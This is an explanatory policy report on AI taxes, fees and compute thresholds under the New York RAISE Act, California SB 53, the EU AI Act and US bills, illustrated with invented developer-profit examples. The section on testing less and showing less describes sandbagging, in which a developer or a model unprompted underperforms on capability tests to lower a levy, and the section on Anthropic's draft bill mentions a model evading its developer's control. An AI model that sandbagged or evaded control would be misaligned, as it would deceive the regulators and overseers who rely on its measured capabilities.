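# Capability-linked levies and thresholds in AI regulation, and how they change what developers build and disclose

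## What is a capability-linked levy, and what is it meant to do?

A capability-linked levy is a compulsory charge on an AI developer that starts, or rises, when the developer's models become more capable. It may be a tax, a licence fee or a yearly charge for oversight. Capability means what a model can do, such as writing software, finding security holes or planning a laboratory experiment. Nobody can measure capability directly, so most designs base the charge on something that tends to rise with it, such as the amount of computation used in training.

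*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal government in the US, from water fees on data centres to a tax on layoffs. Most of them don't depend on how capable a model is. A levy that does depend on capability raises its own problem, because it taxes the quality that developers compete to improve and that regulators most need to know about. A developer may respond by changing how capable a model it builds, how hard it tests the model, or what it tells the regulator.

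AI rules often impose a duty instead of a charge. For example, a developer may have to publish a safety plan or hire an outside auditor above a threshold, which is a set value of some measured quantity such as training compute, a test score or revenue. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, follow the OECD in defining a tax as a compulsory payment to government that buys the payer nothing specific in return, so a duty is not a tax. But a duty can still act like a levy on the decision to cross the threshold. If an audit costs $3 million a year and only models above the threshold need one, crossing it costs the developer as much as a $3 million annual fee would. The difference is that the money goes to an auditor, who may find a fault worth fixing, instead of to the treasury.

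People use "safety tax" in two senses. One is a levy, set by legislators, meant to reduce AI risk or to pay for dealing with it. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose something like this in the article presented in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. Firms that fail to comply would face escalating tax penalties, with the proceeds going to public safety research, and safety work would earn credits. The other sense, common among AI researchers, is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe, which researchers try to reduce. For example, the safer version of a model may be slower and cost more to run. No government collects this kind of safety tax.

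### A developer in numbers

The following example illustrates the remaining terms, using invented numbers and an invented scale for a model's capability, *k*. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. A developer earns 100*k* from its model and spends 5*k*² on it. Each further unit of *k* brings in another 100 but costs more than the unit before. The developer makes 900 − 405 = 495 at *k* = 9, 1,000 − 500 = 500 at *k* = 10, and 1,100 − 605 = 495 at *k* = 11. With no levy, it therefore builds to *k* = 10.

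Now suppose a government wants to collect 40 from a developer at *k* = 10. It could do so in several ways:

| Levy | Bill at *k* = 7 | Bill at *k* = 8 | Bill at *k* = 9 | Bill at *k* = 10 | Extra charge for going from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 for each unit of *k* | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Notch: 40 once *k* reaches 8 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
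| Kink: 20 for each unit above 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The total bill at *k* = 10 is the same in every row, but the marginal rate in the last column, which is the extra charge for one more unit of capability, differs widely. The total bill determines how much the developer pays and whether the business is still worth running. The marginal rate affects how capable a model the developer chooses to build. Under the flat fee, the developer owes 40 whatever it does, so *k* = 10 remains its best choice and it keeps 460.

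A notch is a threshold at which the total bill jumps. In the table, it jumps from 0 to 40 when *k* reaches 8. A kink is a threshold at which only the rate on further units changes, such as from 0 to 20. Either can cause bunching, in which firms or products cluster just on the cheaper side of the threshold. Faivre and Cen expect a similar problem in AI. They describe cutoffs based on training compute or model size as brittle, and think firms would restructure around them.

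### What to charge on

A tax's base is what it taxes, and its rate is the charge per unit of the base. Proposals for taxing AI use four kinds of base: inputs, measured capability, size and profit.

The most important input here is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, measured in FLOP. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions the simplest version of a compute levy, a tax on the FLOP each company uses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a more refined version, a mandatory fee for every training run above a threshold. The fee rises with "effective compute", which is the FLOP count multiplied by a government estimate of how efficient the algorithms are. The multiplier matters because developers keep learning to get more out of each operation, so the FLOP count can fall without the models getting weaker. Gordon and Patel point out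 in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training grows more efficient.

Measured capability, which in practice means a test score, is the only base for the levy that targets capability itself. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a "capability-gated" tax on deployment, which would apply to the use of powerful models but not weaker ones. Such a tax needs a way to tell the two apart, and tests are the obvious candidate. Faivre and Cen discuss using scores in the opposite direction, so that firms would pay less if their systems did well on standard tests of safety, fairness or privacy. They consider this design fragile because a firm may pass the test without changing the underlying risk much.

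A levy based on size can use revenue, users or volume of use. The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* proposes a levy of 2.5% on the revenues of AI providers, data centre operators and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) to fund national computing infrastructure and AI research. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for "token taxes", which are surcharges at the point of sale on tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and that companies bill by. Revenue and token sales are only loosely linked to capability. A better model usually sells more, but a large sales force can also raise the sales of a mediocre one. Faivre and Cen add that a token tax misses most of the work of developing a model, which happens before anyone buys a token.

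Profit is even less closely tied to capability. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* starts from the possibility that advanced AI will concentrate profits in a few very large multinationals. But a profit levy collects nothing from a firm that runs at a loss, so for now it would miss some of the companies that build the most capable models. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

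### What the charge is for

The right base and rate for a levy depend on its purpose. Faivre and Cen, at Carnegie Mellon University, name three purposes: correcting harm, funding oversight and sharing gains. They argue that AI taxes deserve a place beside other regulation, partly for practical reasons. Tax offices already assess, collect and audit taxes, firms already file returns, and the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority where other bills often need a supermajority. They also warn that lawmakers struggle to define AI, mobile firms can leave, large firms lobby for exemptions, and a developer may pay the tax and carry on as before. On balance, they favour narrow instruments aimed at specific harms. Their case rests on public finance theory and analogy with older levies, such as those on fuel and tobacco, not on evidence of how AI developers have behaved under a tax.

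A corrective levy makes the developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. Economists call it Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920. Its marginal rate should equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity. If each unit of *k* did 20 of damage to outsiders, the rate would be 20 per unit, regardless of how much money it raised. The developer might then do less of the activity, switch to something less harmful, or pass the cost on to customers. Faivre and Cen count passing on the cost as corrective too, because higher prices reduce demand.

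Such a levy has to be charged on the harmful activity or a close proxy for it, and the payer has to be able to reduce whatever is charged. Trout gives a cautionary example from nuclear power, where the US government charged plant operators for indemnity against accidents and set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers. He argues that this fee can only have influenced how large a plant an operator designed, and gave no reason to run it more carefully. Similarly, a charge on training compute alone rewards a developer for using less compute, but not for making a model of a given size safer. Setting the rate is even harder. Faivre and Cen regard both the probability of an AI catastrophe and its expected harm as speculative. Trout would estimate them by regularly surveying experts, including developers, on how likely disaster is at a given amount of compute.

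A levy meant to fund oversight has to be calculated differently, because its target is a sum of money. According to Faivre and Cen, US appropriations for 2026 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. A levy could raise similar amounts at a low rate, and Faivre and Cen advise keeping it low, since a higher rate would distort choices for no purpose. They are less settled on the base. They suggest training compute, because it indicates which developers need watching, but also argue that the case for funding oversight gets stronger as the base gets closer to profits or revenues. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for their regulator in the US, and New York's oversight charge applies the same idea to AI.

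To share gains, a government has to tax profits or revenue, where the gains arrive, and it can set the rate by how much it wants to collect. A tax on true profit has the advantage of not changing the developer's choice. In the example, a 20% profit tax takes 100 of the 500, and *k* = 10 is still the developer's best choice, because 80% of the largest profit is larger than 80% of any other. Gordon and Patel accept the principle for windfall profits, but they doubt that today's tax system can capture them and expect any real revenue to be years away. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) also lists a more direct route, in which Congress uses its taxing power to acquire a public stake in AI companies.

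A levy can also be meant to slow development, a purpose that Faivre and Cen do not treat separately. Such a levy resembles one that corrects harm, except that its rate is set to achieve a desired pace of development. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a progressive tax on all the compute a company uses for research and development, with a hard cap above it, but leaves open whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable. The tax covers all of this compute because the final training run uses only about 10% of it, and a limit on training runs alone would not restrict the search for better algorithms. The essay favours taxes where harm grows smoothly and caps where it jumps. A government that wanted to prevent any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, would have great difficulty finding a tax rate that did so. The rate also has to be adjustable, because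 a fixed rate would have less effect as AI became more valuable and companies became willing to pay more.

Some people object to a compute tax because of the same effect that others want from it. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, warn that it would discourage data centre construction. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", and accepts that it would have this effect. The dispute is over whether slower automation is worth the lost output.

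A single levy cannot serve all these purposes well. Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that greatly reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A moderate rate would reduce AI use somewhat and raise some money, but a government that wants to correct harm or slow development needs a high marginal rate, while one that wants revenue would prefer a large total bill with a marginal rate near zero.

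### Building less, testing less, showing less

So far the example has assumed that the government can see *k*. In reality, developers have hidden information about their costs and models. Suppose a second developer has costs of 10*k*² instead of 5*k*². Its best choice is *k* = 5, where it makes 250. A regulator that sees a model at *k* = 5 but cannot see costs cannot tell whether the developer could do no better or stopped early. The first developer would make 375 at *k* = 5, so if the regulator took the 250 that the second developer makes, the first would keep 125. Economists call this kind of profit an information rent. Trout sees the same difficulty in AI, where an agency would struggle to learn what well-resourced developers know, and where a developer that pays a risk-based fee has a reason to understate the risk.

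Under the kinked levy in the table, a developer owes 20 for each unit above 8. If the regulator relies on test results, a developer can reduce a bill of 40 to zero in three ways.

- It can build less and stop at *k* = 8. The model really is weaker, and profit before the levy falls from 500 to 480.
- It can build to *k* = 10 and test less. Finding out what a model can do takes elicitation, the effort, tools and prompting that bring out its best performance. A developer that skimps on this may record an 8 in good faith, and then neither it nor the regulator knows what the model can do.
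- It can build to *k* = 10, know that it has done so, and show an 8. Deliberate underperformance in a capability test goes by the name of sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted.

Building a less capable model costs the developer 20, while the other two options cost it nothing unless it is caught or a danger it didn't test for later harms it. The public is better off with the first option, because the other two leave a model with *k* = 10 in use under a label of 8.

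Which of these a developer is tempted to do depends on the levy's base. A charge on training compute gives the developer no reason to skimp on tests, because the results do not affect how much it owes. If the charge is based on test scores, the developer has a reason to do all three. That incentive is stronger if the developer expects this year's score to set next year's terms, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

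## Which laws and proposals tie charges to capability today?

New York has enacted a charge on AI developers that have both trained a large enough model and earned enough revenue, but the amount they owe does not depend on how capable their models are. California and the EU use similar thresholds to impose obligations instead of charges. Most of the tax proposals in the US Congress would be based on sales, energy use, data or profits.

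### New York's oversight charge

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the first version was too vague and had agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer it.

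The charge applies only to large frontier developers, as defined in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A large frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the FLOP total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

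The first version of the Act counted developers as large if they had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to a comparison on Mondaq. A start-up that had raised money for one huge training run but sold very little would have met that test, but it does not meet the new one. It still has to publish a short report on each new model above the compute threshold and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it does not pay the charge.

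Large frontier developers must together cover the cost of administering the Act, in "pro rata shares". The Act has no formula for these shares, so the department could divide the cost equally, by revenue or in some other way, and DIGIT has the power to make rules. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share, which makes the charge resemble a licence fee.

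The choice of formula matters most to the smallest developers above the threshold. Suppose that oversight costs $10 million a year, and that four developers with combined revenue of $100 billion share the cost. A fifth developer, with revenue of $600 million, then trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the department divides the cost equally, the newcomer owes $2 million and each of the others saves $500,000. If it divides the cost by revenue, the newcomer owes about $60,000. (These figures are invented, since New York has yet to collect anything.)

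Under either formula the charge is a notch, because the bill jumps from zero when the developer crosses the threshold. Above the threshold, the marginal rate on capability is zero or close to it. Ten times as much compute or a higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities adds nothing to the bill. If the department splits the cost among developers by revenue, a better model could raise the bill slightly by raising sales. In the example, another $1 billion of revenue would add less than $100,000 to the newcomer's bill, or about 0.01% of the extra revenue.

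Capability could also affect what developers pay by raising the office's own costs. If more capable models cause more incidents or need closer scrutiny, DIGIT will spend more, and all the large developers will share the increase, including those whose models did not cause it. The office is still small. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA, describes the appointment of the office's first full-time employee, with more to follow. Some of the testing will have other funding. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently, has $55 million in donations and capital.

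The Act's duties depend more directly on capability than the charge does. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it will apply when a model does. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

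The developer therefore writes its own capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and must do what it promised. A model that crosses one of these thresholds will usually cost more to release than one that doesn't. The developer can reduce that cost by setting the thresholds high or testing less thoroughly. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that had tested too little to find a danger might well be able to rely on this exemption.

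A developer that breaks these rules, including its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty for failing to file the disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, and a developer that hasn't paid its share also owes an amount equal to the assessment. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is open and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Act may not survive. Davis Wright Tremaine regards it and California's law as prime targets for a federal challenge, since President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

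### Thresholds that trigger duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two thresholds as the amended New York law, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It has no equivalent of New York's charge. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

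Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements resemble California's but add independent audits of safety compliance. If developers pay for these audits, Illinois will in effect have a larger entry charge than California. A developer that operates in Illinois, New York and California does not make a separate decision for each state, because a training run that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP counts in both New York and California.

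The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the field advances, even if the FLOP figure stays the same. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but if the Commission disagrees, the developer must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

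A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can come under the same duties if the Commission designates it. An annex to the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training compute
- the quality or size of the training data
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability
- its reach, including the number of registered users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

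The Commission can also change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. A developer in Europe therefore cannot be sure that a smaller training run will keep it outside the rules, which weakens the incentive to use less compute just to avoid them. But good results on capability tests can also bring extra duties, which would not happen under a threshold based on compute alone.

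The Act imposes no levy on any of this, but a developer that breaks its rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Irwin and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order also used training compute as a stand-in for capability and risk. Compute is an imperfect measure of both, but developers can count it before anyone tests the finished model.

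### A working fee for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is a closer parallel to a levy. Under Article 43, the Commission charges a yearly supervisory fee to platforms and search engines that it has designated as very large. They qualify if they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The fees must add up to the Commission's estimated cost of supervising these companies.

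Each company's share is proportional to its number of users, but its fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company with net income of €1 billion therefore owes at most €500,000, and one that makes a loss owes nothing. Meta has objected that profitable companies pay for the supervision of unprofitable ones. The same cap in a fee for AI developers would exempt those that make a loss.

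Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. It held that the Commission's method for counting users was an essential part of the calculation and should have been adopted in a delegated act rather than in the decisions themselves. The court did not free the companies from the fee, and it left the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

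TikTok had also complained that the Commission relied on inaccurate outside estimates of its user numbers. The meaning of "user" is less disputed than the meaning of "capability", yet the choice of method for counting users still ended up in court. New York has left a similar gap by ordering "pro rata shares" without saying what they should be proportional to. A levy on test scores would need an even more detailed method, covering which tests count, who runs them and how hard the testers try to bring out a model's best performance. The Commission's fee is only an analogy for such a levy, since it applies to platforms because of their size and not because of what their software can do.

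### Taxes on tokens and revenue

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax set as a percentage of what the provider bills for tokens. It would apply only to final consumption, so a company using a model to provide services to other businesses would not pay. Providers below some level of revenue would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues also suggest that a government could wait until AI was producing transformative profits or growth before charging anyone.

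A percentage tax on token charges can raise less from a more capable model than from a weaker one. The more capable model's tokens tend to cost more, but National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* points out that less efficient models can use far more tokens than advanced ones for the same task. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and completes a job in one million, while a weaker model costs $4 per million but needs three million. A 10% tax comes to $1 on the better model and $1.20 on the weaker one.

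Irwin and colleagues compare their proposed token tax with a tax on FLOP. If a developer halves the computation its model needs to produce 1,000 tokens, the FLOP tax on those tokens also halves, but the token tax stays the same if the price does. They see this as an advantage of the token tax, because the output still replaces the same amount of human work. However, they accept that FLOP may be easier to audit, and they are open to combining the two taxes.

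The difficulty of auditing tokens comes from the provider's control over the count. It can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, pass off a cheaper model as a more expensive one, or misreport the hidden tokens that a model generates while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model check the count in three steps:

1. It compares the provider's figures with independent records of usage, without looking inside the model.
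2. If that fails, it charges according to the average number of tokens for that type of model. The idea comes from Norway, where the state has used "norm" rates to prevent tax evasion.
3. If it cannot establish a norm, auditors get access to the process that generates the tokens.

Irwin and colleagues regard the first two steps as unsolved research problems, so only the most intrusive step is available today. None of the steps works well for a company that runs an open model on its own computers, because no outside cloud provider sees the usage. In the second step, a norm may also overcharge an honest provider whose model uses unusually few tokens, if nobody can verify the lower usage.

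A bill in the U.S. House uses the same base for a different purpose. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6, 2026, and it went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. It would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care.

Under the bill, a company would pay the larger of two amounts. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that one is 2% of the value of the company's tokens, and the other is 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or lower. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, describes the first amount as covering the market value of all tokens processed. If so, free use could count. A company with $1 billion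 in AI revenue would owe $30 million based on revenue, but $40 million if it processed tokens worth $2 billion, including those it gave away.

The rates would rise with unemployment. PolicyRisk identifies the measure as U-4, which counts unemployed people who are looking for work and those who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the aim is to let the jobs programme grow with the need for it. For open models, the company that deploys the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

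The tax is indirectly linked to capability, because its rate rises if better models put people out of work and unemployment goes up. But no single developer has much reason to hold back to avoid a higher rate, since its own models have only a small effect on national unemployment and its competitors would pay the higher rate too. The rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI. A developer could build a far more capable model in a year of full employment and pay the same percentage as before.

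Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted a more conventional tax on the revenue of AI companies. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Schatz's office calls it a "progressive non-deductible excise tax", so the rate presumably rises with revenue. A separate draft would trigger a government response once unemployment exceeds 5.5% for two consecutive quarters.

### Taxes on data, energy and ownership

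Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona favours new taxes on digital advertising revenue, the use of data, and the excess profits of AI companies, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the American debate. A data tax, like a compute tax, charges for an input. If the rate depended on the volume of training data, a developer could pay less by training on less data or by choosing its data more carefully, and careful selection might not weaken the model. Ramzanali lists three kinds of data tax and expects model makers, platforms and data brokers to pay them. The excess-profits tax more closely resembles the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by developers to share any extreme profits.

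Other senators would charge for energy or hardware. Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use, and Osmonbekov reports that Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax as part of changes to how AI data centres are taxed. An energy tax roughly taxes computation, but it also falls on the everyday use of models and rewards more efficient chips. The US has already charged for hardware in one case, through a 15% fee on sales of certain AI chips to China. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* cites this fee as a sign that a tax on inputs could work.

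Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest charge. His office's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes it as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each face a one-time tax of 50%, which would give Americans a stake in the companies. According to Infostart, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in gross AI revenue, and they would pay in shares.

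If the full 50% applied as soon as a company's revenue reached $200 million, a company worth $4 billion would owe nothing at $199 million and $2 billion in shares at $200 million. This notch would give its owners a strong reason to delay sales or move some outside the definition of AI revenue. They would have less reason to build a weaker model, because the threshold depends on revenue, and a company can hold back sales while its research continues. For companies already far above the threshold, a one-time tax adds no tax on further capability gains, though they might fear that the government would impose it again.

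### Rules that act on danger

Some proposals respond to what a model might do without setting a rate. Under Eyal and Arbel's tax penalties and credits, for example, the developer of a highly capable model who met its safety requirements could owe less than the developer of a weaker model who didn't. The charge would depend on the developer's conduct, although more capable models may well have more requirements to meet.

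Anthropic's draft of a federal bill would go further than a tax in one respect, because a developer could lose all its income from a model. Mother Jones (2026), citing Politico, reports that the government could stop a model's release or use if it saw a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. New York's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures, but there they determine what a developer has to assess and report.

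If a developer's own tests were the main evidence of such a risk, a possible ban would discourage testing much more than any of the taxes above. The draft also covers only extreme cases, so a developer whose model posed smaller risks would face no ban and would gain nothing under this rule by making the model safer.

None of these laws and bills sets a rate that rises with measured capability, and none of the 34 taxes on Ramzanali's list uses capability as its base. A less prominent bill may tie a charge to capability. Researchers have proposed levies that rise with capability or an estimate of it, such as Trout's fee on effective compute. The nearest equivalents in law are thresholds, which separate developers above a certain level from those below it but mostly treat everyone above it alike.

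| Instrument | Base | Threshold | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act charge | Cost of oversight; basis for dividing it left open | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue | Pro rata share | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Duties only | 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties, including independent audits | Large AI developers | Cost of compliance | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
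| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Duties only | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act fee | Number of EU users | 45 million a month | Share of supervision costs, up to 0.05% of net income | In operation; court annulled the first fee decisions in 2025 |
| Casar bill | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives the larger tax | Large AI companies | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | In House committees since August 2026 |
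| Token tax of Irwin and colleagues | Tokens billed for final use | A level of revenue, left open | 10% as an illustration | Academic proposal |
| Sanders bill | Company shares | $200 million in AI revenue | 50%, once | Proposed in 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use of a dangerous model | Risk of more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A ban instead of a charge | Draft pitched to Congress |

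## How does a charge that rises with capability change what developers build?

A levy that rises smoothly with capability leads a developer to build a less capable model, and the size of the reduction depends on the marginal rate, not the total bill. No developer has faced such a levy, so most of the evidence comes from economic models. We continue with the invented example of a developer that earns 100*k* and spends 5*k*². We assume for now that the regulator can measure *k* without error and that the levy has no sudden jumps.

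At capability level *k*, the next unit of capability brings in 100 and costs about 10*k*, so without a levy the developer stops at *k* = 10. A levy of 20 per unit leaves the developer 80 from each unit, so it stops at *k* = 8 and pays 160 in levy.

At *k* = 10, a levy of 2*k*² costs 200, the same as the levy of 20 per unit. But the next unit would add about 40 to the bill under the levy of 2*k*², compared with 20 under the per-unit levy. The developer therefore cuts *k* to about 7.1 and pays about 102.

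| Levy | *k* the developer chooses | Marginal rate at that *k* | Levy paid | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Flat fee of 160 | 10 | 0 | 160 | 340 |
| 20 per unit | 8 | 20 | 160 | 320 |
| 2*k*² | 7.1 | 28.6 | 102 | 357 |

The levy that raises the least money of the three holds capability back the most. The developer would even prefer this levy to the one of 20 per unit, because it leaves the developer with 357 instead of 320. A government that judged the levies by revenue would get their effect on development backwards.

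The cut in capability also depends on how steeply a developer's costs rise. Under the levy of 20 per unit, the second developer from the earlier example, with costs of 10*k*², goes from 5 to 4, a cut of one unit compared with two for the first developer. A regulator that cannot see costs therefore cannot predict how far its levy will hold a developer back. This is a serious problem if the regulator wants a particular pace of development, but it matters less for a corrective levy, whose rate depends only on the harm.

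### When building less is worth it

Going from *k* = 10 to *k* = 8 reduces profit before the levy from 500 to 480. The 160 that the developer pays is not a loss to society, since the government can spend it. The levy therefore costs society 20, and is worthwhile only if the reduction in harm is worth more than that.

Suppose each unit of capability causes 20 of harm to outsiders. Society gets 500 − 200 = 300 without the levy, at *k* = 10, and 480 − 160 = 320 with it, at *k* = 8. That is the most society can get, because the levy per unit equals the harm per unit. If each unit caused only 10 of harm, society would get 400 either way, and if it caused less, the levy of 20 would make society worse off. In this example, any levy below twice the harm per unit is better than none, so the regulator has some room for error.

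A levy should reflect the harm added by each further unit of capability. If a model does almost no damage up to some level of capability and a great deal beyond it, a levy on every unit would discourage a lot of harmless progress.

### The cost to innovation

Capability may also benefit people who never pay the developer. This is the most serious objection to a levy, because it could mean that the right policy is a subsidy instead. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that computing is unlike cigarettes, which governments tax because they want people to smoke less. AI is a foundational technology that other people use to develop medicines, translation tools and engineering methods. A tax that made all AI more expensive would reduce these uses along with the harmful ones. Korinek and Lockwood, whom the foundation cites, compare taxing AI's computing resources to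 taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

Suppose each unit in the example does 20 of harm but also brings 30 of benefit to outsiders. The best policy is now a subsidy of 10 per unit, which would lead the developer to choose *k* = 11. Society gets 605 with the subsidy, 600 with no policy, and 560 with the levy of 20. A regulator that followed the textbook rule but counted only the harm would therefore leave society worse off than if it had done nothing.

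Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a tax on computing enters costs early and grows as it passes down the supply chain, because businesses use AI to make other things. If a $1 tax goes through three firms that each add 20% to their costs, the final buyer pays an extra $1.73. Products that pass through more firms bear more tax, for no good reason. Michel also expects workers to bear much of the burden, because less investment means slower growth in productivity and wages.

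Both pieces oppose broad taxes on computing. A levy on only the most capable models would leave most computing untaxed, though Michel's point about chains of production would still partly hold, since other businesses build on those models too. Neither piece estimates the benefits to outsiders or compares them with the harm from a dangerous model. Reason Foundation expects the costs of using less AI to be far greater than the gains. The argument shows that a regulator should subtract outside benefits from harm when setting the rate, but not that those benefits exceed the harm.

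### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

Comparing benefits with harm gets harder when nobody yet knows whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this case in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. They assume the damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when someone misuses it. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely.

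In this model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the model's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would come after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

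A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Faster improvement increases that damage, and it also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, as the critics of compute taxes would expect. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the disaster would be.

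Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this. For each sector, the best tax is

μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × *Q* / (ρ − *g*)

Here μ is the current belief that there will be a disaster, λ is the rate at which one would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. *Q* is the technology's quality, δ is the damage per unit of quality, and γ is the part of that damage the firm bears. The discount rate is ρ, and *g* is the technology's growth rate.

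The tax is proportional to *Q*, which makes it the closest this literature comes to an argument for a capability-linked levy. It can also be very large. If the damage in a sector would be four times output and the firm would bear half of it, the formula, with Acemoglu and Lensman's other numbers and growth of 2.6%, gives a tax of about 71% of what the sector produces with the new technology. At 3.8% growth, the tax is five times output, which amounts to a ban.

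The tax also changes over time. With the slower growth rate, it initially falls by about 1.4% a year, because the fear of a disaster fades faster than quality rises. A levy with a fixed rate per unit of capability would instead increase every year. To follow the formula, a regulator would have to keep cutting the rate per unit as long as nothing went wrong.

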